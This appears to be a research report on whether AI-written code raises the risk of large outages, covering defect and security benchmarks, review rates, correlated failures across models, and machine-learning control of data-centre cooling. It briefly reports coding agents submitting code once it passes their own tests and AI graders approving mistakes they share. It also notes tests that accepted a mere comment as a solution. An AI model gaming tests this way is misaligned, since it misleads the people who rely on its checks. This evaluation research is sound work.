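The Microsoft outage and the ground stop show only that conventional software and equipment can fail at this scale. One involved a change that engineers released slowly, and the other involved an upgrade that had already failed once. The two largest failures that week had separate technical causes, although several large failures so close together looked like evidence of a common one. IBTimes Australia also lists failures at Amazon Web Services and United Airlines that month, with separate explanations.

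The indirect view is a reasonable account of a growing risk, but none of the large losses is yet a confirmed example. The OCC could settle the JPMorgan case by finding out whether the release contained a security fix, whether AI had found the flaw, and how long the bank tested the change.

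## Whether AI-written code has more defects

Rushed patches could cause outages even if language models wrote perfect code. The more direct prediction, that a bug in AI-written code will cause the first large loss, depends on how many such bugs there are. AI could increase the number of bugs by writing worse code than people do, or by writing much more of it. One detailed company study suggests that heavy use of AI increases the total number of faulty changes. It is much less clear whether each change is worse, mainly because researchers have rarely given current models and people the same work.

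### How researchers count defects

Most professional programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that a colleague normally reviews before the team merges them into the shared code. Researchers can look for defects before the merge, after it, or once customers are using the software.

The easiest method is static analysis, in which a program scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. A scanner might well have flagged that CrowdStrike's sensor did not check for the end of its list. But scanners raise false alarms and miss flaws that fit no pattern. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tried a well-regarded scanner on the kinds of mistake they were studying, and it performed so poorly that two researchers read every program by hand.

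Exploit tests run the program and attack it. *MACGen* (2026) describes how one benchmark, BaxBench, starts each AI-written web application in an isolated environment and runs expert-written attacks on it. A successful attack proves that the flaw is real, but an application that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable to others. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) rewrote the tests they took from an existing collection because many inspected the program's text, and some would accept a solution that merely added the right comment.

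Other researchers count the issues that reviewers raise. That count depends on how closely the reviewers look, and it includes many issues that never affect a customer because teams usually fix them before release.

After the merge, researchers can count reverts (changes that undo an earlier change), which companies' logs already contain. However, engineers often repair a bug with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and a bug doesn't lead to a revert until someone notices it. By this measure, CrowdStrike's faulty sensor would have counted as a success for nearly five months, and Microsoft's July fix for more than three.

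Production incidents are the closest measure of the failures this report covers. But they are rare, companies seldom publish the details, and often nobody knows whether AI wrote the faulty line.

Much of the published research counts vulnerabilities, which are an imperfect stand-in for accidents. Some vulnerabilities, such as a missing check on the end of a list, can crash a machine without any attacker, but others, such as a weak encryption setting, usually do no harm until someone exploits them.

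### Programmers with and without an assistant

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), an early study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, tested GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, on security-sensitive programming tasks and found that about 40 per cent of its suggestions were vulnerable. The study tested Copilot alone, so it did not show how people would have done on the same tasks or whether they would have accepted Copilot's suggestions.

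Two user studies compared programmers with and without help from Codex, an OpenAI model. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a linked list (a simple data structure) in the language C for *Lost at C* (2022). According to Mousavi and colleagues' summary, the students with AI help wrote more correct code and had less than 10 per cent more critical security bugs than those without it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 participants five security tasks for *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. The tasks may explain much of the difference between the results, since a linked list offers fewer chances to make a security mistake than encryption does.

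Mousavi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 44 professional Java developers. Each developer did one task with Copilot, which by then used GPT-4o, and a different task without any AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other, which was harder, was to connect an application to a user's Gmail account through Google's authorisation system. The researchers told all the developers that they would assess the code's security as well as whether it worked.

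All the connection programs worked. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. But none of the assessed programs in either group was fully secure. On the connection task, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it chose an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify a safe one. Nobody in either group checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so an impostor could pose as the server. Only four of the 44 developers said afterwards that their connection program was insecure.

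The researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on security. This is weak evidence that the effect is zero, because when everyone makes the same mistakes, a study can't show which group is more careful. The functional result also matters, because programs that don't work rarely reach customers. An assistant that doubles the number of working programs without changing their security therefore puts more vulnerable software into use.

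### What current agents produce

Wu and colleagues tested six models much newer than GPT-4o, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, as coding agents working without human help. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 in public software and 35 in companies' private code. For each, they removed the vulnerable code and asked the agent to write it again in three separate tasks: filling in the missing function, writing the whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software had to do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

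The agents' code worked in 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the 450 tasks, but it both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4 to 25.1 per cent. Claude Fable 5 had the best score.

Results varied widely by type of weakness. Across the six models, 34.3 per cent of attempts at memory-safety tasks were both functional and secure, compared with 0.7 per cent for tasks where the danger was revealing private information. Memory-safety flaws, such as reading past the end of a list, can usually be fixed with a check close to the code in question. To avoid revealing private information, a programmer has to know which data a response may contain, and the instructions didn't include this. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents write secure code mostly as a by-product of writing tidy code, and seldom analyse how people will use or attack it.

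Every task came from a place where somebody had already written a vulnerability, and for the public software the researchers deliberately favoured harder cases, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure. It doesn't show that agents are better than people either, because choosing tasks this way automatically gives the original programmers a score of zero. A fair test would also include places where people wrote secure code and count how often agents add a flaw there.

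Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. An agent writing new software would have no original to copy, so its error rate could be quite different.

### Whether newer models are safer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, used a similar method on 186 tasks from Python projects. Their best-performing agent on function, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57 per cent of the tasks and code that was also secure for 11.8 per cent. They also compared two generations of Google's Gemini within the same agent software:

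| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

The newer model did better on function and on the combined score, but the difference between the two, shown in the last column, doubled. A user who accepted every working program would have ended up with twice as many vulnerable ones. With two other kinds of agent software, Gemini 3 Pro's working code was less secure than its predecessor's on tasks that both could solve.

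The security company Veracode reports even less progress. It gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that could each be done in a secure or an insecure way, and the models chose the insecure way 45 per cent of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The figure is often quoted as the share of all AI-written code that is insecure, but it covers only tasks with a known insecure way to do them. It also includes no comparison with people, and Veracode sells products for managing software risk.

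A year later, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found an average pass rate of 56 per cent, almost the same as before. GPT-5.5 passed 68 per cent of the tests, while six of the eleven new models passed between 50 and 53 per cent. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) shows that the models avoided cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, only 15 per cent of the time.

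In all these results, the function of AI-written code has improved faster than its security when nobody asks for security. They provide little evidence about whether a newer model's code is more likely to fail on its own in ordinary use. To find that out, researchers have to follow real software over time.

### Reliability in a working company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company that sells online business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the company took no part in the analysis.

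The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Some of the increase had other causes, and the researchers' more cautious estimate for AI alone is about 1.5 times as many. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes.

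This is the best evidence that heavy use of AI doesn't cause a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because the researchers had no data on production incidents and a latent defect might not cause a revert for months. Bug fixes also increased faster than other work. The researchers used a model to estimate that bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times. The records don't show whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones that AI had written. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who made it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, which is slight evidence against AI creating the extra bugs.

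The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with unlimited access to the tools and many new projects. According to He and colleagues, Google's 2025 DORA report, a survey of the software industry, put AI adoption at 90 per cent. Such high adoption makes it harder to compare AI users with non-users reliably, because the few remaining non-users may differ in other ways.

Two companies that sell tools to software teams have published more alarming figures. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reported 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one, or about 1.7 times as many for AI. Part of this gap could exist because AI pull requests are larger. At He's company, AI-authored pull requests changed about 56 per cent more lines than others after the June 2025 target. If the same was true in CodeRabbit's sample, AI code had only about 8 per cent more issues per line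 (1.68 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 1.08). People may also give AI different kinds of work, and an issue in review can be anything from a serious bug to an untidy name.

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported that incidents per pull request had risen by 242.7 per cent, to more than three times the earlier rate. This measure is closer to real harm, and such a rise would be very serious. But companies that adopt AI quickly may also be growing quickly, cutting staff or recording incidents more thoroughly, any of which could raise the figure. Neither company's number isolates the effect of AI, and both companies benefit if customers worry about that effect. The result in He's paper doesn't refute either number, since a company can have more incidents without more reverts.

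### Keeping old software working

Software that runs banks and phone networks needs years of maintenance, during which a change to one part can break another, which programmers call a regression. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, tested how well AI agents avoid regressions. In each of 100 tasks, agents started from an old version of a Python project and worked towards a later one, with an average of 233 days of human development between the two. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent read the failing tests and wrote requirements, and another changed the code.

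Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the projects without breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two models, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, did so in more than half. Each developer's newer models always scored higher overall than its older ones, and those from 2026 had improved the most.

The rules forbade the agents to run the tests themselves. A coding agent in real use would normally run them and fix some regressions before anyone saw its work. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how often the human programmers had broken their own tests. They compared the models' code with the programmers' only on style. All 20 models scored worse than the people on a standard index of maintainability, even though the models had changed fewer lines.

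That index is a formula that gives lower scores to code with features such as complicated branching, so a low score doesn't prove that later programmers will struggle. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help. It found no sign that the AI help had made the code harder to extend. They also cite studies in which AI-written code added complexity or needed more rewriting. The long-term effect on maintenance is still uncertain. It matters here because code that nobody understands well is a likely place for latent defects.

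### Twice as many changes

Even if AI-written code is exactly as reliable as human code, more of it means more failures. Suppose a company releases 1,000 changes a month and 1 per cent of them cause an incident, which makes 10 incidents. If the number of changes rises to 2.09 times as many and the rate stays the same, the company will have

1,000 × 2.09 × 0.01 ≈ 21

incidents a month. To stay at 10, the rate would have to fall to

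10 ÷ 2,090 ≈ 0.48 per cent.

To keep incidents from increasing, each change would have to become about half as likely to cause one. A company whose failure rate stays "flat" while its output doubles has twice as many failures. If the rate rose as much as Faros reports, to 3.43 per cent, there would be about 72 incidents a month.

The reverts at He's company follow this pattern. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs. Reverts per pull request therefore fell by about 22 per cent, but they would have had to fall by 44 per cent to keep reverts per developer constant. The company had also hired more developers, and its total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times the earlier level.

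This arithmetic is a good guide to small incidents but a poorer one to large losses, because it gives a bug in an internal chart the same weight as a bug in a payment system. Doubling the number of changes doubles the risk of a large loss only if the extra changes go to systems that matter as much as the old ones. At He's company, the extra changes went mostly to newer code. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by about 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 and by about 12 per cent in older ones, though the latter rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

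The defect rate also depends on code review, and each reviewer at the company had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

Public projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use got a human review. The typical rate for those with signs of AI use was 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so a few prolific people may account for most of it.

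Less human review doesn't have to mean more bugs if something else finds them. One company gave AI much of the review work, and the share of its pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

### AI as a remedy

The argument that AI will reduce defects is that models can both write and check code, and they don't get tired. Wu and colleagues tested the simplest approach by repeating their experiment with one extra sentence telling the agent to make its code secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's score for code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, while its score for functionality alone fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points on the combined score, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained just 1.

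Such advice seems to have helped older models less. Zhao and colleagues' prompts already included a general reminder about security. When they also told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its combined score rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent. When they asked it to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the score was 14.5 per cent, and the share of programs that worked fell from 57 to 50 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks contain different tasks, but it suggests that newer models can write more secure code than they do unprompted.

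A model can also review code after writing it. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of their developers' conversations with Copilot and asked it to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated encryption settings and 42 per cent of the missing checks on the server's name. On the Gmail task it gave some useful warnings about storing passwords and keys but missed several other flaws completely. An AI review is therefore well worth having, though it won't catch every flaw. Someone also has to ask for it, and only two of the 44 developers had clearly done so.

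Reviewing code with a second model might reveal flaws that the first one missed. In Wu's experiment, at least one of the six models wrote working and secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model. This is an upper limit on the benefit of using all six, because a company would still have to identify the secure version. No model succeeded on the other 252 tasks. If models tend to miss the same flaws, adding more reviewers will help less than expected.

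AI-written tests have a similar limitation. One of Wu's agents, Kimi-K3, wrote a program to import archive files, along with its own tests. It found and fixed a bug in how the program handled damaged files, and expanded the tests from 27 checks to 33. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because the agent had not accounted for malicious uploads in either its code or its tests. Its tests were still useful, since the damaged-file bug is the kind that causes accidents without an attacker. *DualGauge* (2025) found that agents sometimes submitted code as soon as it passed their own tests, without checking it against the task's requirements.

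AI may do the most good in code that people wrote long ago. Anthropic's Mythos model exposed flaws at Bank of America, and each correct patch for one removes a vulnerability that might otherwise have remained for years. Hasty patches cause outages, which count against this benefit. But the easily found old bugs will eventually run out, while the benefits of fixing them last, so the balance should improve with time unless new code introduces bugs as fast as patches remove them.

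A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. Engineers could have used formal proof to check that CrowdStrike's sensor never reads past the end of its list. Most software has no such proof because experts take a long time to write one, but language models could make the work much faster. A model's mistakes in a proof do little harm because a separate program checks every step.

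However, a formal proof cannot catch errors or omissions in the specification. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have saved the spacecraft. Agents in Wu's experiment did worst when nobody had written down the requirement. So far, the argument for formal proof depends more on logic than on measured defect rates in ordinary software.

### From web services to plants and aircraft

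None of these studies tested software that controls a chemical plant, a power station or an aircraft. The benchmarks use general-purpose languages such as Java, Python and C, and He's company writes online business software. Engineers often program industrial controllers in specialised languages. Models have probably been trained on far less code in these languages, so they could make mistakes more often.

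Makers of aircraft and reactor software generally have to show how each requirement leads to a piece of code and a test, and they change the software slowly. A plant may also have a safety instrumented system. These protections work against bugs in AI-written code as well as human-written code, so a given defect rate should cause far fewer accidents in these systems than in a web service, provided that companies don't relax the process to keep up with faster programmers.

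The kinds of mistake may carry over to control software better than the error rates do. Agents in Wu's experiment were fairly good at local checks and very bad at requirements that depend on how people will use the software. Control software depends on many similar facts about the equipment, such as how quickly a valve can close or what a sensor reports when it is wet. A model working only from the written specification seems likely to miss such facts. People miss them too, and nobody has compared the two on this kind of work. Researchers could compare them safely by giving agents and engineers the same control task with a simulated plant and counting how often each damages it.

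Much of the software behind recent large outages was not classed as safety-critical. CrowdStrike's sensor and Microsoft's gateway were commercial products that received ordinary commercial testing, though hospitals and emergency services depended on both. Findings about everyday code therefore apply fairly directly to such products. CrowdStrike's bug was a memory-safety error, the type that the agents in Wu's study avoided most often. Even for this type, about two-thirds of their attempts failed to produce code that was both working and secure.

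## Whether AI-written code makes separate systems fail together

A higher defect rate means more failures, but most of them will be small and happen at different times. A mass failure needs a shared cause, such as the CrowdStrike bug. AI-written code could also cause a mass failure if separate companies end up with the same flaw, even though each believes it has its own program.

### How shared risk changes the worst year

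Engineers who design backup systems have to estimate how often the main equipment and the backup will fail for the same reason. Many use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that the model divides each unit's failure rate λ into an independent part λᵢ and a part λ_c that comes from a shared cause:

λ = λᵢ + λ_c and β = λ_c ÷ λ.

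β is the share of a unit's failures that have a shared cause. The model assumes that every unit fails when the shared cause occurs.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious software failure in a year. If all the failures are independent, about 10 firms fail each year, and the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Now suppose that β is 0.1. Each firm then has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing alone and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing along with all the others. The average number of failures a year is still

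1,000 × 0.009 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 9 + 1 = 10,

but the final 1 comes from an event that hits all 1,000 firms about once in 1,000 years. In an ordinary year the firms would see about nine failures instead of ten, so they would have almost no warning.

AI could therefore make each firm more reliable and still make mass failures more likely. If it halved each firm's yearly risk to 0.5 per cent but raised β to 0.4, the average number of failures would fall to five a year. But all the firms would fail together about once in 500 years (0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002), twice as often as before.

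The assumption that every unit fails is too strong for most software, because firms run different versions and some machines will be off. If each shared event instead hit a random fifth of the firms, the original tenth of the risk would produce about 200 failures together, about once every 200 years on average.

Nobody seems to know β for AI-written code. A checklist in safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic units of safety equipment and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and the devices they trigger. But these values are for duplicate equipment within one system, and Rausand and Lundteigen call the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, note that most models of common-cause failure rely on operating data. For AI-written code in separate companies, that data would have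 to show which failures had the same origin.

### Where a shared cause could come from

A joint failure needs a root cause, such as a bug, and what Rausand and Lundteigen call a coupling factor, something the units share that exposes them all to that cause. Their examples include the same software, procedures and staff.

AI-written code could make different companies' systems fail together in several ways. A popular model could make the same mistake for thousands of customers who ask for similar programs. If companies also use that model to review the code, it may miss its own mistakes. Models may also steer programmers towards the same libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that many programs include. And a supplier that uses AI can send one faulty update to all its customers.

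When a supplier ships faulty software, all its customers receive the same fault, but separately generated programs share a fault only if models keep making the same mistake. Researchers can measure how often models do this.

### People make the same mistakes too

Engineers hoped long ago that separately written programs would fail independently, so that two would rarely be wrong at the same time. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer.

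*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program passed 200 tests, and the researchers then ran a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 joint failures.

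Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested one explanation, that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, more testing could reduce total failures while raising β.

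Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Over the next million tests, 27 of those programs never failed, but there were 429 tests on which two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such tests would be expected.

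Many of the faulty programs had the same geometric error. They needed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The error appeared in all three languages and in agents from several companies.

Joint failures were therefore 3.7 times as common as independence predicts among the agents' programs, and about ten times as common among the students'. But the ratio depends heavily on which programs are in the group. It was 155 among the agents' programs in Pascal, the language the students used, so the agents' lower overall ratio doesn't show that agents are less alike than people. The experiment does show that using a different model or programming language isn't enough to make failures independent.

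Testing can't rule out separate systems failing together either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when they must almost never fail.

### Different models, similar errors

The interceptor program is a single task, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems. On average, 65.9 per cent of pairs of faulty programs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would by chance. For edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8 per cent. Some of this overlap must arise because some tests are harder than others, which would affect human programmers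 too.

All six coding agents in Wu and colleagues' security experiment failed on the same 252 of the 450 tasks. Even if every agent had failed at the worst agent's rate of 83.6%, independent failures would have produced only about 154 such tasks (450 × 0.836⁶). The shared cause may have been the instructions, which included nothing about security.

Outside programming, models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, worse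 than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

The studies disagree about whether better models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models did, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' faulty programs overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that weaker ones shared. Nogueira's result is more relevant because it concerns code, but the study didn't test the largest models. If Kim's pattern also holds for code, progress in AI could reduce the number of failures while raising β.

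Few of these studies compare models with people, but that comparison is needed to tell whether AI adds any correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes it for forecasting, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This is a reason to suspect that models are more alike than people, but forecasting is a very different task from writing software.

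### One model as writer and reviewer

A reviewer who shares the writer's misunderstanding will probably approve the mistake. Nogueira and colleagues measured a similar effect by having several programs vote on each answer. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models gave 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 per cent for five programs from the same model.

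Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked an answer correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong when the grader and the graded model came from the same company.

Neither experiment tested code review directly. A reviewer can run the program and look for a particular kind of fault, which may be easier than avoiding the fault while writing. Copilot, for example, corrected most of its own outdated encryption settings when asked. A company that has AI review its code should still gain something by using a different model from the one that wrote the code, and probably more by adding a human reviewer or a test based on the original requirements.

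### Invented packages and shared libraries

Models sometimes tell programmers to install packages (ready-made code from a public registry) that don't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned were invented, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found that 81 per cent of invented names each came from only one model.

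The 104 names are good evidence that models from different companies can put the same error into unrelated programs, but weak evidence that a mass accident is coming, because a missing package normally causes an error as soon as someone tries to install it. The main danger is that an attacker will register one of the names and put malicious code there, in which case any resulting disaster would be an attack rather than an accident. Churilov found that about 1 per cent of the invented names had been registered within six months.

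Real libraries could be a more dangerous link between systems, because a latent defect in one can simultaneously stop many of the programs that include it. Programmers already relied heavily on shared libraries before language models existed. None of these studies measured whether models concentrate that reliance on fewer libraries.

### Why companies might choose the same model anyway

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease.

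In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second chooses from a ranking whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas a separate ranking would give it a fresh estimate. Under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does best to use it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

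The theorem's point about incentives also applies to software. A company that picks the most reliable coding model gets the benefit itself, while the added risk of a joint failure falls partly on everyone who depends on several such companies. The theorem itself doesn't apply directly, because companies aren't competing for a limited supply of correct programs.

A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), sets a bound on the loss from monoculture in one hiring market and concludes that it doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This is reassuring about everyday decisions, but it is weak evidence about a rare event in which many systems stop at once.

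### How AI could make systems less alike

Correlation between models matters less if companies would otherwise all use the same product. Suppose 48 firms each ran one of the programs that the agents wrote for Ron and colleagues. No input in the million tests could have caused more than 21 of them to fail, because the other 27 programs never failed. If all 48 firms had bought one supplier's program with the circle error, a single input could have stopped all of them. Cheap AI-written code might lead more companies to build their own software, which would lower β.

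A popular product has many users to find its bugs and a supplier to fix them, while private programs may each contain bugs that nobody else will report. Companies that build their own software might therefore have more small failures but fewer mass ones.

Engineers can also use AI to create variety deliberately. *Galapagos* (2024) describes a tool that produced 234 equivalent variants of 30 reference programs. It used such variants to protect against bugs in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Ron's result shows that even imperfect variety helps. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on 131. But the worst groups still failed on 419, because a vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs share.

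Programs with identical flaws also need the same trigger to fail at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 firms run programs with a fault that appears on 429 inputs in a million. If each firm receives different data, each round of inputs causes an average of

1,000 × 0.000429 ≈ 0.43

failures, so the failures are scattered over time. If all the firms read the same data feed, the same fault stops either none of them or all of them. A calendar date, an expired security certificate or a change at a widely used online service could also act as a common trigger. Most ordinary business data could not.

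### Which links have caused mass failures

Of the possible links between systems, only a shared supplier has a clear record of causing a large loss. The example is the CrowdStrike outage, which apparently didn't involve AI. AI could make such failures more frequent by adding defects to widely used products. Different models wouldn't have to make similar mistakes, because one bug from one supplier would be enough if the release reached everyone too quickly.

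Experiments have firmly established that separately generated programs repeat the same errors, but no public outage seems to have come from this. The evidence that AI reviewers share the writer's blind spots is also fairly strong, though it comes from voting and grading, not from reviews in working companies. The claim that AI increases dependence on the same libraries is only plausible.

AI companies are suppliers too, and an update to a popular model could make thousands of coding agents start repeating a new mistake on the same day. Each customer would still have its own review process and release schedule, so the failures would probably be more spread out than CrowdStrike's. They could happen at once if the agents had direct access to live systems, or if the mistake had no effect until the same date in every program.

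## How much control machine-learning controllers have over plants, grids and cooling

Gartner's forecast of an AI-caused blackout can come true only if a trained model can change what equipment does without a person's agreement. Such models run the cooling in some data centres, and one runs a distillation column in a Japanese chemical plant. Grid operators that have described their AI tools mostly use them for forecasts and recommendations. A trained model could therefore already cause a physical accident, but the most autonomous models seem to run fairly small pieces of equipment.

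### From a thermostat to a learning controller

Every controller repeats three steps. It measures something, decides what to change, and acts by moving a valve, fan or switch. The standard industrial controller, called PID (proportional, integral, derivative), works from the error e, the difference between a target and the measured value. Its output is

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e(t) dt + K_d de/dt.

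The first term in a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to error that has persisted, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the constant that multiplies each term. A PID controller is good at holding one quantity steady but can't work out the best combination of settings for a whole plant.

Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to simulate possible sequences of moves over the next minutes or hours. It picks the best sequence that stays within the limits, makes the first move, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) point out in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that somebody has to build, check and maintain a detailed physical model for each building.

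Reinforcement learning avoids that work. The program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that score well. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018), Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated data centre and had to design only the reward. Their controller did 22 per cent better than the model-based controller that came with the simulator.

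Luo's team, from Google, DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane, had no accurate simulator, so their controller, BCOOLER, learned from real buildings. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. Its reward r was the energy used, with a minus sign. In formal terms, BCOOLER had to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y and c(sₜ, …) ≤ u,

where γ determines how much later rewards count. The first condition keeps each action aₜ between fixed limits, which a program can guarantee by never proposing anything outside them. The second keeps future measurements, such as a water temperature, below a limit u. No program can guarantee this, because it depends on how the plant responds.

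BCOOLER therefore relied on predictions. For each decision it generated about 100,000 permitted actions, and a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained measurements that would follow from each one. The spread of their predictions, σ, served as a measure of uncertainty. BCOOLER discarded an action if

μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the average prediction and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the limit is 9°C, the average prediction is 8.6°C, σ is 0.3°C and α is 2. The sum is 9.2°C, so BCOOLER would reject the action even though it expected an acceptable temperature. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for uncertainty, and occasionally tried a less certain one to gather data.

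### Cooling, from advice to control

A trained model can advise people, set targets for a conventional controller, or drive the equipment itself. When the model only advises, a person has a chance to notice its mistakes, but bad advice can still cause an accident, as in Arnold and Toner's chlorine scenario, where operators trusted a model's incorrect "safe" output.

Cooling at some Google data centres moved from AI recommendations to automatic control within about two years. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the cooling systems used around 40 per cent less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators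 found the recommendations useful but too laborious to carry out, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without their involvement. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling at several data centres.

Other operators may well make the same request, because once a model's advice is usually good, paying someone to approve it starts to seem unnecessary.

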